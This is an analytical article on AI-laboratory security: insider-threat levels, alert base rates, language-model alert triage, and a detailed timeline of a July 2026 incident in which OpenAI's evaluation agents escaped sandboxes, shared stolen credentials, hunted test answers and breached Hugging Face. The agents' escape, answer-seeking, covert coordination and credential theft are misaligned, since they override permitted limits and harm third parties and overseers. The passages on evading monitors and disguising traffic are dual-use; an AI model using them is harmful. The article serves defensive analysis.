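| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Minimal |
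| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million (insiders have much less money but more access) | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state services in routine operations | Up to $10 million | Likely to change how the organisation works |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Likely to change how the organisation works |

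Level 3 is the first designed to stop insiders, so it is the minimum for a laboratory worried about its own staff. It adds formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme. The upper two levels could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each laboratory to decide which level each insight needs.

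### Whether watching staff does more harm than good

Researchers read outside their own projects and try unusual things late at night, and some of their best work begins that way. If every unusual search might bring a call from the security team, cautious people will search less, and some researchers may leave for a laboratory with less monitoring. Monitoring can also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing, because an employee who gathers documents to show a regulator looks much like a thief. Ding said he was keeping evidence of his work to conceal a theft, but another employee could give the same explanation honestly.

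Suspicion may also fall more heavily on some researchers than others. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, but he indicated that he was unlikely to dismiss the charges. Honest researchers with family in China could reasonably worry that an analyst will treat their trips home as evidence.

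These drawbacks are real, though hard to measure. One way to reduce them is to give fewer people access, so that there are fewer people to watch. If 15 people can open a design document instead of 300, analysts have 15 histories to examine after a leak, and any attempt by someone else to open it is suspicious by itself. But narrower access can hurt research more than monitoring does, because it keeps curious colleagues from reading documents that logging would let them read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that engineers and other staff often need to share a technique widely before they can use it. It makes sense to restrict the few insights that only a small team needs, and to rely on logging for those that hundreds of people use.

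The laboratory can also monitor its security analysts. They are insiders who can see everyone's activity, and one of them could look up a former partner or help a thief avoid detection. The laboratory can require a written reason for each search and record every search in a log the analysts can't alter. It can also hide account holders' names until a score passes a set threshold, then require approval from someone outside the security team before an analyst sees the name. This slows an investigation slightly, so urgent cases need an exception, with a review the next day.

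Published rules also help, and they should tell staff what the laboratory records, how long it keeps the records, who may read them and what happens after an alert. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for anyone travelling to certain countries, including China. A rule based on a laptop's location is fairer than one based on nationality, because it applies to everyone who travels to the restricted countries. Honest staff don't need the exact alert thresholds, and a thief would use them to avoid detection, so the laboratory can keep them secret.

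None of this justifies reading everyone's private messages to catch leaks. That would do the most damage to trust, and it would still miss leaks made in person, such as in a conversation at a party. Logging access to checkpoints and the most sensitive design documents is much easier to defend because it covers a small part of anyone's working day. The rules should also name a channel, outside the security team's control, for reporting wrongdoing, so that an employee with a genuine concern doesn't need to copy files in secret.

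## Setting alarms that staff can act on

A laboratory that monitors checkpoint reads, outbound traffic and every account will soon have more alerts than its security team can read. Most of them will be false, even if each detector is very accurate.

### Why rare intrusions drown in false alarms

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why most of a detector's alerts can be false even when it rarely flags innocent records. Its example is a small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions. Each attempt leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in the million belong to intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 1,000 also raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alerts are right.

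The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of records that belong to intrusions (0.00002 in this example), d is the share of those records that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by d and f while ignoring b. Because b is so small, lowering f helps far more than raising d. If f falls to 1 in 100,000, 67% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion record, and 58% are still real if it catches only 70% of them.

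Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting an alarm once about half its alerts were false. He based this on studies of power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run such experiments on security staff. In real alert queues, the share of false alerts is usually much higher. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. *CORTEX* (2025) gives estimates of the false share ranging from 40–45% in industry reports to nearly 99% in empirical studies. The range is so wide that these sources probably count different things as false.

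According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. A laboratory can set its own target based on how many alerts its staff can check. If they can properly check 20 alerts a day and the network produces a million records a day, the combined false-alarm rate of all detectors has to stay below about 1 in 50,000.

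Making fewer judgments also reduces false alarms. Software that gives each of 500 accounts one score a day makes 500 judgments instead of a million, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces one false alarm every two days. Axelsson accepts that his assumptions fit less well when software looks for accounts whose behaviour has changed, because a stolen account may leave far more than ten records. The disadvantage is that a daily score can come almost a day after the intruder gets in.

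### Requiring two signals

Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of intrusion records and wrongly flag 1 innocent record in 1,000, and staff receive an alert only when both flag the same record. If the detectors err independently, staff receive a false alert for one innocent record in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), but they are alerted to just 49% of intrusion records (70% × 70%).

| Rule for raising an alert | Intrusion records caught, out of 20 | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are right |
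|---|---|---|---|
| One of the detectors alone | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Either detector | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Both detectors, independent errors | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Both detectors, one in ten of the first's false alarms also triggers the second | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Staff need only one alert per intrusion, so a pair of detectors can miss half of the records and still catch the intrusion. If an intrusion left ten records and each independently had a 49% chance of triggering both detectors, at least one would do so 99.9% of the time. The actual figure is likely to be lower, because records from one stolen account tend to look alike, and a pair of detectors that misses the first will often miss the rest.

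The last row of the table is more worrying. One innocent event often triggers several detectors at once, as the researcher's trip to Tokyo did. Switching on a new cluster does the same, because it brings unfamiliar machines, first-time connections and large transfers in one morning. Staff can estimate the overlap by counting how often two detectors fired together during a month they have since examined and found clean. They should also take the two signals from different systems, so that an intruder can't silence both from one machine.

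Even the 91% depends on Axelsson's assumption of two intrusions a day. If a laboratory suffers one serious intrusion a year, the same pair of independent detectors raises about 365 false alarms a year and five correct ones, so about 1% of the alarms are correct.

Many security teams use a looser method called risk-based alerting, in which software adds up points for related alerts and staff look first at the highest totals. Companies that use it report large gains, including a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, but these are their own accounts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently on eight sets of labelled alerts. They scored each alert by its severity rating, the number of alerts close to it in time, the number of different rules that had fired, its rarity and its irregularity.

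In the set where true alerts were rarest, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. Staff who reviewed the top 10% of the combined ranking would have seen 43 of the 44, compared with an average of 28.6 if they had ranked by severity alone. The researchers took the weights for each feature from the other seven sets, so they had not tuned the ranking to the set they tested it on. Still, the top 10% contains 919 alerts, and fewer than 5% of them are true. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network.

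The number of different rules that fired within an hour was the best single feature. Rarity did no better than chance on average, which is a concern for anyone who plans to monitor a research network for unfamiliar events. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a related problem in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published designs. His scoring system gave less weight to signals that fired often. When the simulated staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the system's detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A scanner that examined each program's contents caught 95% of these attacks with a few false alarms a day. However, when the harmless programs came from unfamiliar software-building tools, the scanner alone raised between 57 and 539 false alarms a day. Researchers who build their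 own software could easily cause the same problem.

Combining signals also requires knowing which events are related. In Canale's simulation, following the links between people, devices and services raised the detection rate for attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, with false alarms limited to ten a day. When he removed the list of who owned which device, a person's laptop and account counted as separate suspects, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%.

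Waiting for a second signal delays the response. Uetz and colleagues got their best results by counting alerts both before and after the one in question, so a score based on a one-hour window is ready only 30 minutes after the alert. When they counted only earlier alerts, which allows an immediate decision, the chance that a true alert ranked above a false one fell from 92% to 75%. They call this drop manageable, but ranking by severity alone achieved 72%. A thief with a fast connection could copy the weights within those 30 minutes, so a few kinds of alert are too urgent to wait for confirmation.

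### Deciding which alerts wake someone

A simple rule for night alerts compares the harm that a quick response would prevent with the cost of a disturbed night:

wake someone if (chance the alert is right) × (harm prevented by acting now instead of in the morning) > cost of waking them

If a disturbed night costs $500 and acting at once would prevent $1 million of harm, an alert with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right is worth waking someone for. But a laboratory that judged each alert separately in this way would wake its staff for almost anything that involved model weights, and each false alert would make them less likely to act on the next. The laboratory therefore also needs to limit the total number of false alerts at night, for example to one a week.

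At a million records a day, about 2.3 million records arrive over seven eight-hour nights. To stay within that limit, the detectors that can wake someone may together raise only one false alarm over all those records. Even the pair of independent detectors in the table would wake someone with false alarms two or three times a week.

With so few places available, they should go to the alerts where acting immediately prevents the most harm. If the CUSUM detector described earlier finds a thief who is taking 10 GB a day, waiting from two in the morning until nine lets him take about 3 GB more, which hardly matters. But an intruder with a stolen administrator account can get into dozens of other accounts in those seven hours. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the wait as something to calculate, because responding to every signal wastes effort when intruders are rare,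 and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

Tripwires are the best alarms to wake someone for, because they have almost no innocent causes. If staff touch a decoy by accident once a year, and the laboratory has one intrusion a year with a 50% chance of touching it, one alert in three is real. For the pair of detectors, at the same rate of intrusion, the figure is about one in 75. Decoy credentials are usually better than decoy files, since a search program may open every file in a folder but somebody has to try a credential deliberately. AI agents weaken this advantage, because an agent that gets stuck may try any key it finds, though staff would want to know about that too. The absence of alerts is only weak evidence that there is no intruder, because one who already knows which file he wants may never touch a decoy.

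A laboratory with a small team might start with these rules:

| Alert | When staff see it | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a decoy credential | At once, day or night | Suspend the account that tried it |
| A checkpoint read matches no job, and the same machine's outbound traffic rises | At once, day or night | Block the machine's outside connections |
| Several unrelated machines stop sending logs | At once, day or night | None |
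| CUSUM finds a slow rise in outbound traffic | Next morning, including weekends | None |
| A researcher opens far more documents than usual | Next working day | None |
| An unfamiliar program runs in a sandbox | Only if other signals raise the combined score | None |

### When software should stop a job by itself

Software responds to attacks faster than people do but makes different mistakes. In Canale's simulation, a person who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Software that acted on a language model's verdicts took 8.9 minutes but contained 17 attacks, and 2 of its 16 actions a day were taken against innocent activity.

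On a research network, a training run is the most expensive legitimate activity for a false alarm to stop. Suppose a run uses 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. A sudden stop destroys half an hour of work on average. If staff then need two hours to check the alert and one hour to restart, the run loses 3.5 hours, or $87,500. A laboratory could tolerate one such false alarm a month, but one a day would waste about 15% of the computing time and stretch a 90-day run to about 105 days.

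Stopping the run may also achieve little. A thief who is copying saved checkpoints doesn't need training to continue, so it is better to block the suspected machine's outside connections. A training job that reads its data from internal storage can keep running without those connections, so a false alarm disrupts almost nothing. Stopping makes more sense if an intruder seems to be altering the run or controlling its machines, but a person should normally make that decision, because the laboratory can still return to an earlier checkpoint if that decision comes an hour late. An automatic stop would also help a saboteur, who could halt training at will by setting off the alarm.

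### Silencing false alarms safely

Staff who receive too many false alarms start to silence them. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, which leaves blind spots that a skilled intruder can exploit. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so they tend to outlive their purpose.

Staff should therefore limit each exception to a particular account or machine, record the reason for it and set an expiry date. For example, ignoring large reads by the backup account from the backup server until March removes a nightly false alarm at little risk, whereas ignoring all large reads at night would also have hidden the theft in the invented case.

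Tuning can make a system look better than it is, because people adjust the rules using attacks they already know about. The system Canale recommended detected 113 of 128 simulated attacks of the types he had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. A laboratory should keep some types of attack out of tuning and measure detection on those.

### Language models that sort alerts

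A language model can read an alert, search the logs and then close the alert or pass it to a person. This could save a great deal of work, but if the model closes a true alert, staff may never look at that intrusion. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, and Ndichu and colleagues found few tests in working security teams. The field evidence includes a study of 45 analysts who used GPT-4 and Microsoft's trial of its own product with novices, which nobody has independently replicated.

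In one of these, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by then an old model, 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The model saw one alert at a time and had to search for the surrounding evidence itself. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its work, and the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts with each.

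The model often mistook an empty search for evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches found anything, it dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts under four of the five methods. Asking it to review its own decisions made the results worse. Under one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a stricter procedure. One copy of the model investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second looks for flaws in that conclusion without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a third decides. The third copy can close an alert only if it has evidence of an innocent cause or the search was sufficiently complete. This procedure missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed 18.4% of all alerts to staff. If a person needs ten minutes per alert, the work falls from 208 hours to 38. The model took 12.7 seconds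 and cost about 11 cents per alert. On a smaller set, the first copy working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as all three together, so better investigation may have mattered more than review by the other two copies.

These results are encouraging, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scan, which are very different from an intruder reading checkpoints through a stolen account. The base rate of attacks was also unrealistically high. The procedure passed on 12 of the 1,022 innocent alerts, or about 1.2%. At that rate, if only 1 alert in 10,000 were true, as in the security centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, staff would receive about 117 innocent alerts for every true one. That is far better than reading all 10,000, but the share of true alerts would still be well below the level at which Axelsson expected operators to trust an alarm.

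Running several sorters does not solve the problem, because their errors overlap. All five original methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only about nine misses in common.

Newer models have done better in some tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but it missed one of the five true alerts in a second set of 35. GPT-5 also received the relevant recording of network traffic, so it didn't have to find the evidence itself, a step where GPT-4.1 often went wrong.

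Canale tested two of Google's models, including the recent Gemini 4, on combined alerts from his simulation. They removed about 90% of the false alarms but also lost 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected (31–44%). He then improved the earlier stages and set fixed rules on what the model could close. The most serious alerts went straight to staff, and the model could close others only when it reported high confidence. The improved stages detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached staff regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it lost four attacks. Canale was testing a design he had proposed, with near-perfect logs, so a laboratory should expect worse results.

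An intruder can also mislead the sorter by putting plausible explanations into text that it reads, and Canale found that telling the model to distrust such text did not prevent this. With the fixed rules in place, an attacker who tried this failed to hide any of seven attacks, because each one also raised an alert that he couldn't influence. This small test supports using evidence that an intruder can't easily falsify, such as the firewall's count of bytes sent.

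A laboratory can get much of the benefit by using the model to rank alerts for staff and letting it close only the low-risk types that staff have listed in advance. Tripwire alerts should go straight to staff. Staff should also read a sample of the closed alerts to find poor reasoning, though this will rarely reveal a missed intrusion. If the model closes 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real intrusion, a random sample of 50 has a 1 in 200 chance of including it.

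## Escalating an alert: the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face case

An analyst who receives a true alert can still misread it, or understand it and let the activity continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI's staff had noticed those agents misbehaving at least three times before the break-in.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI ran them with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes that had no direct internet connection. The agents reached the internet through flaws in OpenAI's internal package mirror. Agents in separate tests also shared techniques and stolen credentials by leaving files for one another on the mirror. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and went looking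 for them. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how long each warning went without effect. The count in the table starts on 11 July, when the agents first took data from Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | What staff learned | Distance from the breach | Days until the next step | What was missing |
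|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have disallowed internet access | 46 days before | 32 | Probably interpretation |
| 27 June | An agent is scanning the internal network | 14 days before | 8 | A decision to stop |
| 5 July | Agents control the package mirror | 6 days before | 11 | Interpretation, then any signal |
| 16 July | An AI agent has broken into Hugging Face | 5 days after | 3 | Interpretation |
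| 19 July | Someone is misusing the mirror's permissions | 8 days after | 1 | Speed |
| 20 July | The two intrusions are the same | 9 days after | 1 (public disclosure) | Nothing |

Around 26 May, an internal team saw both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain whom the team told or how the team interpreted what it saw. Staff may have missed the danger, or recognised it but had nobody obvious to report it to. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on the company's own decisions. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and is separately reviewing how it handled them.

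The alert on 27 June was correct, and so was most of the analysis that followed. A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to find which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the mirror as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

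They probably didn't stop it because they thought strange behaviour was a normal part of a test of hacking ability. A lack of authority seems an unlikely reason, because eight days later responders took the whole mirror offline on the day they found the compromise. They also ended their investigation too early. The previous evening, agents had gained administrator rights over the mirror and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. A list of the mirror's administrators would have shown both accounts.

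Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the mirror and it failed. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, added programs and changed settings. The agents had first taken control nearly nine days earlier. The responders opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt mirror online by 01:16. They also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the mirror's developer. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

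Staff had repaired the mirror without dealing with the agents' habit of attacking it. Responders had traced the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about it. Only the people who had handled the earlier alert knew.

Less than 12 hours after the rebuild, the agents tried again, and three requests to outside addresses through the mirror failed. Another succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, and within 16 hours the agents had built a new message board. A failed attempt to use a route that staff have just closed is a strong signal, because it suggests that whoever used the route is still active. After a repair, a laboratory should set an alert for such attempts and keep it on for several weeks.

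This quick return also makes it doubtful that stopping one run on 27 June would have prevented the breach. Stopping it might have gained only a few days, as the repair did. A pause would have had a better chance if it had lasted until somebody read the agents' messages and worked out why they kept leaving their sandboxes.

OpenAI's monitoring alerted nobody for more than 11 days, starting on 8 July. The agents took their first data from Hugging Face about 76 hours after regaining internet access, so under Schwartau's rule, detection and response together had to take less than 76 hours. The dwell time of eleven and a half days was shorter than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but more than three times as long as the rule allowed.

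The agents' transcripts contained the evidence, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding agents, not on research runs. The Reuters report *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cites four people who know OpenAI's practices. They said several evaluations often run at once and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

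The three alerts from OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came on weekends. This may be a coincidence, as OpenAI doesn't describe its weekend staffing. But a laboratory that runs agents seven days a week needs people available every day who can judge an alert.

### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent whose underlying model it couldn't identify. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July.) Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found agents in a hacking test controlling an internal server. Somebody could have asked whether the same agents had reached Hugging Face. A list of connections wouldn't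 have made the answer obvious, since AI researchers use Hugging Face all the time, but the message board held Hugging Face's credentials.

By then Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so this delay mainly hurt OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in another test found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in readable parts of the mirror. They used it to make themselves administrators again, then moved into the surrounding cluster.

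OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day about unusual requests linked to the mirror's permissions. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that gave them access to 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool, which an intruder might use to interfere with monitoring. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

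On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's mirror, so each company held part of the evidence. When a laboratory asks a breached supplier whether its data is safe, it should also ask for the addresses, accounts and file names the intruder used, and search its own logs for them.

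OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Unnamed people told Satter and colleagues that OpenAI hadn't realised its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement, by which time Hugging Face had called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said their article contained several inaccuracies but didn't respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's report, published a month later, confirms the order of events.

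### Fifty-eight hours inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company as saying it recovered the actions from logs on an outside sandbox the agent had used. About 28% date from the first two days, before the agents had taken any data from Hugging Face's systems. The company could study those actions afterwards but could hardly have raised an alert about them at the time.

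The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI, they first obtained data from a production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and took their last action at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

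| Step | Time since the first data |
|---|---|
| Agents share production credentials on the message board | 26 minutes |
| An agent runs its first command on a production machine | 11.5 hours |
| One stolen credential gives administrator rights in several clusters | 18 hours |
| Agents download private source code | 44 hours |
| Last recorded action | 58 hours |

The harm from each hour of delay is unusually clear in this case. Cutting off access within an hour would have been too late to protect the first credentials but would have prevented everything else in the table. Responding on Sunday afternoon would still have saved the source code.

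The 18-hour step also depended on an old provisioning error. According to the IT firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the error had given one shared account full administrator rights across several clusters. If the account's rights had been correctly limited, the responders would probably have had more time.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's software uses a language model to separate important security signals from daily noise, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. In noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the system didn't rank them as critical or combine them in time. Both accounts can be true if the system combined the signals only after the agents had spent a good part of the weekend inside Hugging Face's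 network.

SANS, a security training organisation, published a similar assessment by Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem with the Cloud Security Alliance. Lee explains that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Risk-based alerting tries to solve this problem, but having such a system wasn't enough. It has to raise the score with each related signal and make sure a high score reaches a person.

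That final step seems to have been slow at Hugging Face. The company's list of fixes includes better alerting, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which implies that this wasn't happening before. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert or the first page (an urgent call to someone on duty), so outsiders can't tell how much of the 58 hours was dwell time and how much was response time.

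The agents' traffic was also hard to recognise. They set up no server of their own and sent instructions and stolen data through public services, including more than 100 single-use addresses on one service that records web requests. They stored some instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and a program on each compromised machine fetched new commands from that dataset every five seconds. The machines' ordinary job was to process Hugging Face datasets, so the destination was less unusual than the exact five-second interval, and a filter that looked for suspicious destinations would not have flagged the requests.

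Lee recommends decoys, including false accounts, credentials and even clusters, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. He co-wrote the paper that makes this recommendation and says readers should discount his enthusiasm accordingly. Still, OpenAI's account supports the recommendation, because the agents tried keys they found in public datasets, an archive of leaked text and cluster storage. A false key in Hugging Face's cluster storage would have had a good chance of catching them on the Saturday.

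### Analysing the intrusion without the usual models

The agents carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, one every 11 seconds on average. An analyst spending 30 seconds on each of the 17,613 recorded actions would need about 147 hours to read them all. Hugging Face instead used language-model agents to reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

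Investigators first tried leading commercial models, but they had to submit large amounts of attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

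The model's help mattered because the agents had disguised much of their traffic by compressing and scrambling it. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. If they had relied on it, they might not have replaced the rest.

The logs were also misleading in places. Lee reports that they contained long passages of the agents' commentary, and test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). An agent can record a success that never happened, so investigators have to check its claims against independent evidence such as network records. Hugging Face used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

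Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Lee points out that a provider's promise of exceptional access doesn't replace a model the defender has already tested. An AI laboratory can use its own models without outside filters, but if one of them is the suspected intruder, the laboratory should preferably use an unrelated model for the analysis.

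### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI's remedies address most of the failures in its timeline. To address missing signals, it is setting a common minimum level of monitoring across its research environments, including identity systems, networks and the services that control clusters. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, the tripwires mentioned earlier, and automated probes that test whether controls still work.

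OpenAI's largest change has been to extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its leading models. It aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

For slow or mistaken decisions, OpenAI has set a schedule:

1. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity.
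2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
3. If the paged teams can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building tools that end an evaluation if nobody answers and that stop every job of a chosen type at once. It needed such a tool in July, when staff reported that all jobs using the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running. They stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

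The rule about pausing is the most valuable of these changes because it requires staff to prove that a flag is false to keep a run going. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The flag was correct, so they could not have met the new requirement. On 19 July, the full hour would have ended at 13:03, well before the agents obtained the 956 secrets.

OpenAI should count a flag as false only if the flagged activity didn't happen or somebody had approved it in advance. Explaining where the activity came from is not enough. Under a looser definition, the responders on 27 June could have called the port sweep false because it came from a known test.

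The schedule also leaves two gaps. It starts only when a monitor has found something, so it doesn't limit how long agents can act unnoticed. OpenAI also attaches the deadlines to its monitors of written reasoning, whereas the June and July alerts came from ordinary security and system monitoring. OpenAI plans a common procedure for alerts and for problems that employees notice themselves, like those seen in May, but it hasn't published deadlines for that procedure.

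An hour would also have been too long to protect Hugging Face's first credentials, which were on the message board in 26 minutes. For assets like these, software has to block the connection and let people review the decision afterwards.

Pausing too readily has drawbacks, which OpenAI doesn't estimate. Suppose its monitors read a million transcripts a day and wrongly mark 1 in 100,000 as severe. Staff would receive ten false pages a day and have half an hour to clear each one. Tired staff might begin to clear them without much investigation.

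Alerts that are correct but minor may be a greater burden than false alarms. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during the training of the model behind the breach, but most of the cheating only involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Axelsson's problem was that intrusions are rare, whereas misbehaviour is common in these tests, so staff can easily receive a correct alert and still learn little about danger. The planned severity levels may therefore matter as much as the monitors. OpenAI intends them to cover unauthorised coordination between agents, which the staff who saw the message board in May and June had no clear instruction to escalate.

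A smaller team deciding what to read first could start with the transcripts of agents that have spent a long time on a task no model has solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents also joined the discussion more often when OpenAI let them work for longer.

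### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the agents

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives no method, data or false-alarm rate for this claim.

The claim is plausible. The models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders, and the attempts OpenAI observed didn't affect the logs its monitors read. A fairly simple monitor could have detected an agent planning to leave its sandbox. In a separate preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that a second model reviewing each risky action would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript tested.

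But the timeline allowed for more than a day's notice. The agents regained internet access 76 hours before the breach and created the new message board about 60 hours before it. If the monitor had caught either event immediately, OpenAI could have claimed more than two days' notice. The company may be cautious in its claim, or the monitor may have missed those events and reacted only on 9 July, when agents took control of the machine beneath their sandbox. Knowing which action triggered the page would help explain the difference.

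OpenAI also studied this incident closely before making the claim. It writes that hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. If the same knowledge shaped the monitor, its success on these transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident. Canale's system, for example, did far worse on types of attack that he hadn't used to tune it.

More importantly, OpenAI already had more than a day's notice, as its staff had investigated a correct alert 14 days before the breach and a serious compromise six days before it. One more page would have prevented the breach only if its recipients had stopped the tests, so the claim relies on the new pausing rule at least as much as on the monitor. To judge both, an outsider would need to know how many pages the same monitor would have sent throughout June and July, including those for harmless runs.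 Staff could have treated one or two pages a day as emergencies, but with hundreds a day, the important one might have waited in a queue.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's searches miss things even with hindsight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story published after the August report, describes findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found that OpenAI's agents were already uploading oddly formatted files to Hugging Face on 13 May, 59 days before the breach, through two accounts they had taken over. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched the agents' known behaviour. Nobody has found evidence that these probes led to a breach at the time.

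OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May. Its August report describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. Two people familiar with another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, said that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered the activity.

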